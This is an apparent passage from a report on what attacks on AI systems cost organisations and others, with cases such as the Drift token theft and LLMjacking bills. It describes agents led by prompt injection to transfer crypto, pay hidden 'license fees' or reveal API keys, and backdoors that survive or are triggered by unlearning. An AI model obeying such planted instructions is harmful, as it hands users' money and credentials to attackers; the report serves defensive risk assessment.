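Like fines, some other consequences belong to more than one class. Overtime is operational and financial, and losing customers is reputational and financial. If a regulator orders the retailer to stop using its agent, the consequence is legal and immediately operational as well.

The financial class overlaps the most with the other classes, because their consequences can also be measured in money. The white paper's definition increases the overlap by including indirect losses. Almost any serious attack causes some indirect loss, if only the time people spend dealing with it. The financial icon would therefore be blue for nearly all attacks and wouldn't help readers tell them apart.

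Overlap does little harm when people are looking for consequences, and may even help. If the lawyer and the finance director both list the fine, the retailer has written it down twice, which is much better than each of them leaving it to the other. But the fine will then be counted twice if someone adds up the losses. A simple precaution is to enter each item once, in the class where it begins, and note which other classes it affects. The fine would go in the legal row with a note that it costs money, and the finance director would leave it out of the financial row.

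ANSSI notes that some kinds of impact may in certain contexts be indirect impacts or aggravating factors, which offers another way to deal with overlap. Reputational damage often fits this description. The retailer's customers would probably never have heard about the attack if the retailer hadn't written to warn them. If the law required the warning, a legal consequence led to a reputational one, which led to lost sales. The retailer can record the lost sales once and treat the bad publicity as an aggravating factor.

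Although the classes overlap, they make the costs of an attack easier to find than a single question about money would. The people who know about court cases are rarely the people who know about staffing. The classes also differ in timing and in what reduces the harm. The retailer has to deal with the unanswered messages on Monday, but a lawsuit may take years. Spare staff would help with the backlog but not the lawsuit. Some legal consequences, such as an order to delete a model, aren't payments, although they may be expensive to carry out.

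The overlaps between classes are therefore a minor problem that careful record-keeping can fix. The lack of a class for harm to other people is more serious, because harm that fits no class is never recorded.

### How other schemes treat harm to other people

Other lists of harms from AI are better on this point, though most leave out something else. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems, has an entry called *External Harms*. "External" means outside the attacked system, so the entry includes harm to the organisation that owns the system, such as financial or reputational harm, as well as harm to users and the general public.

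The "External Harms" entry lists no legal or operational harm, probably because ATLAS is about what attackers do. Attackers may try to embarrass a company or steal from it, but they don't impose fines. Disruption also has its own entries, such as denial of service. A company that used "External Harms" as its checklist would consider harm to its customers but could overlook regulatory penalties.

The French white paper uses ATLAS entries to describe the path of each attack. Its sheet on model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model, ends the path with harm to the users whose sensitive data the attacker has taken. The sheet on membership inference ends with an impact on society. So Campus Cyber and Hub France IA recognise harm to other people, but none of their own four classes covers it.

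*AI Security Map* (2025) sorts impacts by who suffers them: consumers, non-consumers, society, and the companies that provide AI systems. Including non-consumers is valuable because an attack can violate someone's privacy or spread false information about them even if they have never used the system. The paper summarises the harm to providers as damage to finances and reputation. Some organisations don't fit neatly into one group. The invented retailer, for example, may have bought its agent from another company, which would make it both a customer of that company and a provider to its own shoppers.

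*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) is much more detailed. Its table of harms, HARM66+, includes financial, legal, operational and reputational harm, as well as many harms to individuals, such as loss of privacy, blackmail, fraud and wrongful legal action. The table makes it clear that the same term can apply to different victims. Reputational harm, for example, can affect a company or a person whose private messages the attacker publishes. The drawback is the table's length. Busy managers can answer five questions about every AI system they have, but they are unlikely to go through dozens. Some entries, such as carbon emissions and electronic waste, also have little to do with most attacks.

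The list of technical impacts by Kiribuchi and colleagues is at the other extreme. They collected impacts from existing guidance and grouped them by the component affected and by whether the harm is to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The list helps trace the technical effect, the third step of the procedure, but does not help with the later steps.

CNIL, the French data protection authority, considers consequences from the point of view of the people affected. Its dossier on the security of AI systems titles the step on impacts "consequences for people". Like ANSSI, CNIL then estimates risk from severity and likelihood, so an organisation that followed both French authorities would have to rate severity from two points of view.

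| Scheme | How it sorts harm | Harm to the organisation | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBIOS, by ANSSI | By kind of impact | Missions and services, governance, finances, legal position, image and trust | Human, material and environmental impacts |
| White paper by Campus Cyber and Hub France IA | By kind of consequence | Operational, financial, legal, reputational | No class |
| ATLAS entry by MITRE | By who suffers | Financial, reputational | Users and the general public |
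| *AI Security Map* | By who suffers | Financial and reputational damage to providers | Consumers, non-consumers and society |
| *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* | By victim and kind of harm | Financial, legal, operational, reputational | Many kinds of harm to individuals |
| Technical impacts by Kiribuchi and colleagues | By component and technical property | None, only effects on the system | None |

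### Does harm to others come back to the organisation?

The missing class would matter less if harm to other people always led to a fine, a lawsuit or lost business for the organisation, because the four questions would then capture it indirectly. A similar idea appears in the debate over what companies should tell their investors. Under the "financial materiality" view, companies need only disclose risks that matter to investors, because harm to others will eventually cost the company money. Supporters of "double materiality" want companies to report harm to others even if it never costs the company anything.

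*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on AI, using 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which AI systems had contributed to harm, collected from three public databases. Most of its categories, such as malfunctions, discrimination and fraud committed with AI, are unrelated to attacks on AI systems, and only one of its 24 types of risk covers security vulnerabilities. The results therefore concern harm from AI in general.

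The study compared the incidents with 18,229 documents that 328 companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies registered with the SEC must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and may be liable if they mislead investors. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages on AI risk into the 24 types. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human coder's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident, so its filings could be checked for that type of risk.

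In half of these cases (950), the company hadn't disclosed the type of risk either before the incident or in its next report. In 845 cases it had disclosed the risk both times, in 99 only afterwards, and in 7 only beforehand. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of "system failures", which include errors, lack of robustness and security vulnerabilities, but for 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

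Disclosure also varied with who was harmed. The share of incidents with no disclosure was 41% when the victims were individuals or organisations, 53% when they were groups of people, and 78% when the harm fell on society. Two incidents from November 2024, neither an attack, illustrate the difference. Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the first type of risk but not the second.

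Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings when someone can hold them accountable for it. A person whose privacy is violated can complain, claim compensation or take their business elsewhere. If an AI system makes public debate slightly worse for everyone, hardly anyone has a claim. The figures only partly fit this explanation, since companies also failed to disclose more than half of the privacy and discrimination incidents.

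The researchers tested whether the matches were accidental, arising simply because companies list many technical risks and few social ones. They shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year, a thousand times. Companies had disclosed the risk in advance for 1% of social system harms, compared with the 29% expected by chance. The gap between system failures and social system harms also remained when the researchers compared incidents within the same 13 companies.

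This is good evidence that harm to others often fails to appear in what companies tell investors. It is weaker evidence that the harm costs companies nothing, because the researchers observed disclosures, not costs. A very large company may leave out a risk whose cost was small for its size, even if a lawsuit costing the same amount could bankrupt the invented retailer. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, although the researchers believe that such incidents harmed Amazon as well.

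Disclosure is somewhat better for attacks on AI systems than the overall figures suggest. Security vulnerabilities were among the best-disclosed types of risk, though between 30% and 42% of these incidents had no disclosure. Across all types of risk, the share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Meta's annual report of January 2026 mentions prompt injection against AI agents as a possibility.

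A company can disclose a risk without mentioning the people it would harm. In a study of 383 disclosed incidents involving the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, the relevant passages named only the company as the party harmed in 245 cases. If a retailer wrote in its annual report that prompt injection "could harm our business", this would count as disclosure, but readers would not learn that a customer's address might end up with the wrong person.

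Companies that only use AI systems seem to be the least prepared. They had disclosed the type of risk in advance in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that had supplied the system. Allmendinger and colleagues think deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss how AI systems differ from other products. For example, a supplier can change a model without telling the deployer.

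SEC filings are limited evidence of how companies assess risk. They exist to protect investors, so they concentrate on losses to the company, and an internal risk register could include harms that the annual report leaves out. But a register built from the white paper's four classes would leave out much the same harms, because each class is about what happens to the organisation, and a harm that has no effect on the organisation fits none of them.

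Fines turn harm to outsiders into a cost that a company has to consider in its risk assessment. But fines and lawsuits depend on somebody finding out what happened, so the law can't protect outsiders in every case. The retailer's customer who moved house may never learn how her former partner got her new address. If she doesn't, she won't complain, sue or shop elsewhere, and the retailer will record no consequence for her in any of the four classes. Yet only the retailer could have protected her, by limiting which records the agent can read. Adding a fifth question to the other four takes a few minutes, and without it the managers might never discuss that limit.

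## Operational consequences

A resource exhaustion attack can stop an AI system, and its users then have to wait or do the work themselves. In many cases the system keeps running, and the disruption comes from responding to the attack.

### How an attack disrupts work

A system that gives wrong answers can cause more work than one that is down. Suppose an insurer discovers that someone poisoned the model it uses to sort claims. Staff have to sort new claims by hand, and the old ones may have been sorted wrongly. If the model sorted 2,000 claims a day for 60 days before anyone noticed, there are 120,000 to check. At three minutes each, that is 6,000 hours, or nearly four years of one person's working time. The insurer would probably check only the claims that an attacker had most reason to influence, and accept that it will miss some errors.

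An agent with permission to act in other systems can also do damage there, and repairing the agent doesn't undo it. If a retailer's agent changes 5,000 order records over a weekend, 200 of them on an attacker's instructions, restoring Friday's backup would remove the 4,800 good changes along with the 200 bad ones. To reverse only the bad ones, staff need a log of each change and the message that prompted it.

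In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could reset passwords and typically replied in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). Attackers then found that they could have a password reset link for someone else's Instagram account sent to their own email address. In its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta said that the AI-assisted recovery tool had worked as intended, but that a bug in separate code had prevented the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account.

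The breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to a filing in Maine that Gizmodo reported. Meta disabled the tool that day and cancelled the outstanding reset links, but this did not help people whose accounts the attackers had already entered. Meta therefore put every potentially affected account behind a security check and told the users to choose new passwords. It also had to fix the faulty check before relaunching the tool, and began a review of similar recovery processes across its platforms.

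The filing lists 20,225 people as affected. SecurityWeek explains that the true number could be lower, because some owners may have reset their own passwords. But the figure could easily understate the disruption, since it leaves out everyone who was locked out of an account while the tool was off.

An owner can decide to switch off a tool, as Meta did. Customers and suppliers can also cut their connections to an attacked system without the owner's agreement, and they may cut off products that the attacker never damaged.

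### The Drift case

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Drift connects to other programs, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. It does this with OAuth tokens, strings of characters that let one program use another without a password.

The intrusion began on 22 March 2025, according to the incident log in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The attacker got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, and later reached Drift's cloud servers and stole the customers' tokens. This was a conventional break-in that didn't require tricking the chat agent's model.

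From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and access keys (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

Salesloft, Salesforce and Google disconnected Drift in stages. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email product, and it cut Drift off from Google Workspace, its package of office software. Salesforce blocked Drift from connecting to Salesforce itself, the messaging service Slack and the marketing tool Pardot. By 29 August, Salesforce had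 also disabled all of Salesloft's other connections to Salesforce, according to Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025). At 6 a.m. Eastern time on 5 September, Salesloft took Drift offline for everyone.

Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform as a precaution. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, found evidence only of limited reconnaissance there. The platform's users still spent at least nine days without a link to their customer records. They could make calls, send emails and book meetings, but their activity no longer appeared in Salesforce, and some automated tasks stopped. Sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Users could not import contacts from Salesforce but could upload them as spreadsheet files.

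The platform's own AI agents kept working with the last data they had received from Salesforce. An agent could therefore summarise that data accurately and still be wrong about a deal, because a colleague had since updated the record in Salesforce.

Salesforce and Salesloft restored the link on 7 September, but records in the two systems had changed separately, so Salesloft's staff contacted each customer to reconcile the data before turning synchronisation back on. Drift returned on 16 September with its core chat and reporting functions, while Salesloft was still restoring some of its connections to other programs.

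The figure of 700 organisations counts those whose data may have been stolen, not those whose work was disrupted. Every Drift customer lost the chatbot on 5 September, including any whose tokens the attacker never used. Companies that used Salesloft's sales platform but had never bought Drift lost their Salesforce link.

### Getting the attacker out

For recovery, Campus Cyber and Hub France IA recommend ANSSI's four-step sequence of containment, eviction, eradication and reconstruction, and add a checklist of 16 items. They don't assign the items to the steps, but most fit easily.

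To contain the attack, the organisation takes the compromised model out of service, restricts access to the affected data and switches to a "degraded mode". In this mode, an AI assistant might answer questions but not issue refunds, or there might be no assistant at all.

Eviction removes the attacker's access. Under the checklist, organisations should revoke access keys, change all credentials associated with the AI system and disable compromised accounts. This can be a very large job when the system is an AI agent, because agents are useful partly for the number of other systems they can reach.

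In the Drift case, Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally. But customers who had connected Drift to other programs with API keys, which work much like passwords for software, had to revoke each key themselves at the company that issued it. Larsen and colleagues also advised them to search their Salesforce records for passwords and keys and replace any they found. If a customer had pasted a cloud password into a support request, for example, the attacker might have it. So the theft of a chat agent's tokens could force a company to change the keys to systems never connected to the agent.

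Customers' response work also grew during the incident. Salesloft first told customers that the theft didn't affect them unless they had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Companies that had relied on the first notice now had to start checking. In September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft still hadn't explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account or obtained the tokens.

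The Context.ai case shows why closing an attacked service is not enough. The company offered an AI Office Suite in which agents could act in a user's other applications. In March 2026 it discovered an intruder in the suite's cloud environment, shut down the environment and ended the product. Its *Security Update* (2026), from 19 April, reports that the company later learned the intruder had probably stolen some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. One token belonged to an employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, who had signed up with a work account and granted the suite every permission it requested.

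The attacker used the token to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, got from there into Vercel's internal systems, and read some of the passwords and keys that Vercel's customers stored with it. Vercel (2026) warned these customers to replace the keys before deleting their projects or accounts, because the stolen keys might still open other systems after the deletion. Vercel published its first notice on 19 April and declared the incident closed on 16 October, 180 days later. Context.ai's product no longer existed by the time of the first notice, and Vercel had never been its customer.

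### Getting back a model people can trust

Eradication removes whatever the attacker left behind. This includes removing backdoors from models and resetting the automated processes that train and release them, which could otherwise redeploy the corrupted model. Reconstruction then means cleaning the data, retraining the model, and testing it before putting it back into use.

Both steps are much harder for a poisoned model than for a stolen token. Salesloft published a list of 20 internet addresses that the attacker had used, and customers could search their logs for them. Investigators have much less to search for among a model's parameters. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the opacity of these models complicates incident response and forensic work, and that defenders need new kinds of evidence designed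 for attacks on AI.

Ordinary tests may not reveal a backdoor, because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. Some attacks are designed to start working during a clean-up. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) demonstrates one that exploits "unlearning", a way to remove the influence of selected training data without retraining the whole model. The attacker puts the trigger in two sets of training examples. One set teaches the model to connect the trigger with the attacker's chosen answer, and the other teaches it to connect the same trigger with correct answers. This conflict suppresses the backdoor. When the owner makes the model unlearn the second set, it loses the correct connection and keeps the attacker's. In the experiments, standard measures of unlearning were about the same for poisoned and clean models.

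Unlearning may also fail to remove an existing backdoor. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes research from 2025 in which models still showed backdoor behaviour after state-of-the-art unlearning, unlike models retrained only on clean data. To be confident that a backdoor is gone, an owner may therefore have to retrain the model, which takes time, computing power and data known to be clean. Retraining a small fraud detector may take a day, but a company that bought a large general-purpose model probably can't retrain it and has to wait for the supplier.

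Restoring an earlier version of a poisoned model is far easier than rebuilding it. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA rate rebuilding a poisoned chatbot as complex and only partly effective, and their sheet on poisoned training data lists restoring an earlier version as the only remedy. That seems too optimistic, because the owner needs to have a clean version and know which one it is. With Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the clean version was obvious because users corrupted the chatbot within a day.

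Suppose a bank retrains its fraud model every week and keeps the last eight versions. If an attacker began adding false records to the training data 12 weeks ago, all eight versions are suspect. Even if the bank finds a 13-week-old copy in an archive, that model wasn't trained on the past three months of fraud. The bank has to use the old model and miss newer kinds of fraud, use a recent one that it can't trust, or have staff review payments while it retrains. If it doesn't know when the false records began, it can't tell whether the 13-week-old copy is clean. Dated logs of where each batch of training data came from would help it find out.

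The Salesloft break-in raised the same problem with ordinary software. The attacker had been in the company's code for about five months before Salesloft noticed the stolen tokens, so a July backup would have been no safer than an August one.

### Measuring the disruption

Four measures are practical for most organisations, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
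|---|---|---|
| Hours of outage | Time from the loss of a service until its return | Wrong outputs while the system was running, and the backlog afterwards |
| Time to a trusted version | Time from discovery until a model passes its tests and returns to work | Harm before discovery, and any backdoor that the tests don't find |
| Cases handled by hand | Cases that staff process or recheck because of the attack | Cases that nobody handled, and mistakes made in a hurry |
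| Share of work with no fallback | Tasks that staff can't do without the system, as a proportion of all its tasks | How urgent those tasks are, and how long staff can keep up the rest |

Hours of outage depend heavily on when someone starts and stops counting, even though they look like the most objective of the four. Drift was offline for 11 days, but Pingoru's *Salesloft incident* (2025) lists the incident as lasting 70 days and 19 hours because it stayed open on Salesloft's status page until 14 November. Pingoru's separate entry for the loss of the Salesforce link starts and ends in the same minute on 29 October. Anyone who compiled statistics from these two entries would record one outage at more than six times its actual length and miss another that lasted at least nine days. Both entries also describe the incident as "minor".

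For poisoning, the time taken to restore a trusted version is a more useful measure than downtime, because a poisoned model may never go offline. The organisation should decide in advance what counts as trusted. Otherwise, managers under pressure to get back to normal may declare the model safe without enough evidence. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA suggest simulating attacks before the model returns to service and monitoring it more closely afterwards. Both steps lengthen the recovery but give better grounds for trusting the model when it ends.

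The number of cases handled by hand is the easiest measure to convert into staff time, but it can be misleadingly low when disruption is worst. A company with nobody to take over from its AI agent will handle no cases by hand, so a manager who looked only at that number would conclude that the attack caused no disruption. The share of work with no fallback corrects for this, and it is the only one of the four measures that an organisation can estimate before an attack.

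### Why dependence matters more than technical severity

Campus Cyber and Hub France IA distinguish short outages from extended ones but don't give a number of hours for either, because how long an organisation can tolerate an outage depends on its circumstances. A simple calculation shows how much those circumstances can matter:

Backlog = (cases arriving per day − cases staff can handle per day) × days of outage

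Suppose the invented retailer's agent normally answers 1,000 customer messages a day, and its full customer-service team could answer 900 by hand. A three-day outage would leave 300 messages unanswered. If the retailer had let half the team go, the remaining staff could answer only 450 a day, and the same outage would leave 1,650 unanswered. The backlog would be more than five times as large, although the attack, the flaw and the technical severity score would be the same.

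Technical severity still matters because it affects how long recovery takes. A model that engineers can replace in an hour will usually cause less disruption than one they must retrain. But the connection between technical damage and disruption can be weak. In the Drift case, users of Salesloft's sales platform lost its Salesforce link for at least nine days even though the platform had suffered almost no technical damage. The effect depended on what they used the link for, so a manager who needed the sales forecast was stuck while a salesperson with a list of people to call could carry on.

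404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that Instagram users who had lost their accounts said they had no way to take the problem to a human. An organisation that replaces its support staff with an AI agent saves money, but it also loses the people who would take over during an attack and who might have noticed it sooner.

A second AI supplier may be a poor substitute for those people, because it may fail at the same time as the first. Origo's *Világszerte leállt a ChatGPT, a Grok és a Claude* (2026), from Hungary, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at once in September 2026. A Ukrainian report, УНІАН's *ChatGPT, Gemini та інші чат-боти перестали працювати по всьому світу*, describes simultaneous problems with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, possibly in the same outage. Neither report mentions an attack, and both rely partly on users'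 complaints, but they are still a good reason to check what two suppliers have in common before counting one as a backup for the other.

The surest way to find out how much work can't be done without the AI system is to switch it off for a morning in a quiet period and count the cases staff can't finish.

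## Financial consequences

An attack can cost an organisation money even if all its systems keep running. An attacker may get an AI agent to pay out money, or may run up the victim's computing bill. The victim may also have to pay for investigation and repair, lose sales, or find that a competitor has a copy of its model or secret data. Fines and damages cost money too, but they start as legal consequences, and a falling share price depends on investors' trust.

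Losses from theft and computing bills are much easier to measure than lost sales, because transfer records and invoices show the amounts. Measuring lost sales requires estimating what customers would have bought if the attack had not happened.

### Money that an agent pays out

In May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a digital wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to posts on the social network X. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), the attacker posted a prompt in Morse code that led Grok and a second agent, Bankrbot, to transfer the money. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* adds that the attacker had first sent the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked transfer tools.

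The founder of Bankr, the service behind the second agent, said that about 80% of the money had been returned and that the rest was in dispute. If the rest is not recovered, the final loss will be $30,000 to $40,000. A risk assessment should record both the amount taken and the final loss, because the agents' permissions put the full amount at risk and another victim may recover none of it.

Other attackers ask for small payments. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler found a website with hidden text instructing AI agents to pay a "license fee" in cryptocurrency. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept the fee between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. An attacker would need 30,000 payments of $5 to steal $150,000, and no single victim would have much reason to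 investigate. In Zscaler's test, 4 of 26 language models made the payment. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but never the amount on the website, so there is no sign that a real agent paid the fee.

Refund theft of the kind that hit the invented retailer is less well documented. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes it as a possibility. In a somewhat similar real case, a small British business's chatbot gave a customer an 80% discount after an hour of persuasion. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, but it didn't go through. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* takes the story from a social media post, and it's debatable whether stubborn bargaining counts as an attack.

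This kind of loss is the easiest to limit in advance. If the retailer's agent can refund at most €50 per customer and serve at most 200 customers a day, the retailer can't lose more than €20,000 in a weekend, whatever the prompt. That holds only if ordinary software enforces both limits, because an attacker can try to override an instruction telling the model to keep refunds small.

### Computing bills

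Companies that sell access to AI models usually charge by usage, so someone who steals a customer's API key can run up charges on the customer's account. Security researchers call this "LLMjacking". Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises research by Google and its subsidiary Mandiant, which responded to several such cases in 2026. Some victims' bills grew by more than $100,000 in a day, and some reached $1 million before the attackers lost access.

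Much of the stolen access goes to resellers. One of them, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. An attacker who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night would have to sell almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million, so a thief's earnings from stolen access are a poor measure of the victim's loss.

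A much smaller bill can be more dangerous when the victim has little money. In February 2026, somebody used a stolen API key belonging to three developers in Mexico, who normally spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services. Within 48 hours the developers owed $82,314, more than 450 times their usual monthly bill, and they feared that having to pay even a third of it could make them insolvent. *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* (Maruccia) relies largely on one developer's Reddit posts, and commenters there disagreed about whether the team had exposed its own key.

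The amount billed may also differ from the victim's loss. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lost $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks starting in March, after an attacker got an agent to reveal an API key. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR had nothing to pay. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, nobody noticed sooner because METR routinely ran very large experiments, its dashboard didn't show some of the warning signs to all users, and it had no way to set a spending limit on its keys.

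Some attackers run up bills simply to hurt the victim, which the security company CrowdStrike calls "cost harvesting". *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike found that, in the year to June 2026, this was the most common of the harmful effects listed in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. Hub France IA had known of no attack on a language model with this sole aim, so its account may already be out of date.

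An attacker's aim is hard to infer from a bill. In a CrowdStrike case from May 2026, an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Many seemed to come from the attacker's own customers, though the volume alone could suggest an attempt to ruin the victim. The provider's rate limit then slowed the attack.

A spending cap prevents the worst bills, but it also lets an attacker cause an outage. Once a flood of requests has used up the day's budget, the retailer's agent stops answering real customers too. An outage is usually better than an unlimited financial loss if the retailer has staff to take over.

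### Investigation, repair and lost sales

After the theft, METR hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems, shut down old infrastructure and began monitoring its keys for unusual use. ITPro reports the value of the stolen credits but not the cost of any of this work. Organisations often struggle to estimate that cost because their own salaried staff do much of the work.

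NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), based on insurance claims for cyber incidents of all kinds, gives some idea of the cost of outside help. Among small and medium-sized companies with such costs, "crisis services" averaged roughly $150,000 per claim. Poisoning can add work that an ordinary break-in doesn't. The insurer in the earlier example needed 6,000 hours to recheck the claims its poisoned model had sorted. At €40 an hour, this comes to €240,000, excluding the cost of retraining the model.

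Lost sales can be larger still. Business interruption, mainly income lost while an organisation can't work normally, makes up over half the value of cyber claims, according to the insurer Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025). The figure covers cyberattacks in general and may differ for attacks on AI systems, since stopping a chatbot is likely to interrupt less business than stopping a factory.

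A retailer's loss from an outage is smaller than the value of the missing orders. Suppose it takes €100,000 less than usual during the outage. If €30,000 of those orders arrive the following week, it has lost €70,000 of sales. If the goods would have cost it €49,000, and it can still sell them later or avoid buying them, its loss is €21,000. An AI service that spends almost nothing to serve each extra customer would lose nearly all of the €70,000.

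### Copied models and secret data

Copying a model doesn't take it away from its owner, so the cost of training it is a poor measure of the loss. Suppose a company spent €2 million on a model that earns it €1 million a year. If a thief copies the model and never uses it, the company loses no income. If a competitor uses the copy to win a fifth of the company's customers, the company loses €200,000 a year for as long as the model stays useful. The company may never find out what the thief did with the copy, and so may not know which estimate applies.

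The average cost per stolen record doesn't help much either, because a company's most valuable model might be a single file. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* puts that average at $178 for intellectual property and $160 for customers' personal data, and warns against using its cost per record to estimate the cost of breaches involving millions of records.

Secret data can lose its value faster than a model does. A price list may be worthless to a competitor after a few months, while an unpublished drug formula could lose most of its value on the day it leaks. Sales and research staff know how quickly such data loses value, so they should help estimate the loss.

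### What IBM's figures measure

IBM's yearly study of data breaches provides the most prominent average costs for attacks on AI. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the study, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) announced the latest edition, which covers breaches at 602 organisations worldwide between March 2025 and February 2026. These breaches cost $4.99 million on average, 12% more than the year before.

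The law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 21% of the organisations Ponemon studied had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, up from 13% in 2025. Ponemon studied only organisations that had already had a data breach, so the 21% does not apply to organisations in general. It also uses a different sample each year, so part of the increase could come from a change in who took part.

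Model inversion attacks cost the most, at an average of $6.07 million, followed by prompt injection at $5.89 million, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Breaches in which attackers used AI, mostly to impersonate people or produce malicious software, cost an average of $6 million, but these may not have involved the victim's own AI systems.

These two figures of about $6 million are easy to confuse. IBM's announcement highlights the one for attackers who used AI, while the page for its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) displays "6M" for model inversion. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) instead reported $6 million as the average for all breaches and $4.99 million as the previous year's average, which was actually $4.44 million.

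IBM adds up four components of cost. The 2025 edition defines them and gives an average for each:

| Component | What it includes | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Investigators, audits, crisis management, and reports to executives and the board | $1.47 million |
| Notification | Telling affected people, working out what the rules require, and dealing with regulators | $0.39 million |
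| Post-breach response | Help desks, credit monitoring, new accounts, legal costs, discounts and fines | $1.20 million |
| Lost business | Revenue lost during downtime, lost customers and the cost of replacing them, and damage to reputation | $1.38 million |

SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) calculates that detection and escalation, together with lost business, accounted for about $3.18 million of the $4.99 million total in 2026. The other two components grew faster but still made up just over a third of the total.

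None of the four components lists money that an agent pays to an attacker, a computing bill, the lost value of a copied model or the cost of retraining a poisoned one. IBM's definition of a breach also requires an event that potentially puts confidential data at risk, so the Mexican developers' $82,314 bill would not count unless the thief could also have reached such data. The study may be useful for estimating the cost of a leak, but a company that used it to estimate the cost of any attack on AI would overlook several of the losses described above.

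### Do attacks on AI cost more than other breaches?

Breaches involving model inversion cost an average of $1.08 million more than the average for all breaches, and those involving prompt injection cost $0.9 million more. IBM's researchers, quoted by OODA Loop, say that because these attacks undermine how a model reasons and responds, they extend the repair work "beyond technical recovery into trust and governance". That is plausible, given how hard it is to restore a model people can trust, but the comparison alone doesn't show that the attack on the model caused the extra cost.

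IBM's average cost for model inversion attacks probably rests on a small number of cases. If 21% of 602 organisations reported an attack on AI, that is about 126 organisations. IBM attributes 27% of these breaches to compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins and the same share to badly configured cloud services. If each breach had only one cause, fewer than 60 would remain for model inversion, prompt injection, poisoning and all other causes. Suppose 20 of them were model inversion attacks, of which 19 cost $5 million each and one cost $26 million. The average would be $6.05 million, almost exactly IBM's figure, even though 19 of the 20 victims paid the usual amount.

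The victims may also differ in where they are based. Breaches in the United States cost an average of $11.5 million in 2026, more than twice the global average. American organisations made up 11% of the 2025 sample. If their share was the same in 2026, the rest would have averaged about $4.2 million. A group of victims that was 26% American would then average about $6.1 million, even if attacking a model added nothing to the cost. Organisations whose models hold valuable data may also be larger or more closely regulated, which would raise their costs regardless of the type of attack.

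The individual costs are also uncertain. For the 2025 edition, people at the breached organisations estimated each type of cost by marking a number line, and the researchers extrapolated the value of lost customers. IBM acknowledges that the sample wasn't scientific, that margins of error cannot be calculated, and that respondents may not have answered accurately. It also believes the sample leaned towards organisations with more mature security programmes. A difference of $180,000 between model inversion and prompt injection therefore does not justify ranking one above the other.

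IBM also sells security products, including AI and automation tools, and its article on the 2026 figures advertises some of them. It therefore has a commercial interest in its finding that extensive use of AI and automation in security saves $1.93 million per breach. This is a reason to look for other evidence, but it is a less serious problem than the small, unscientific sample. Ponemon did the interviews, and IBM itself published the method's weaknesses.

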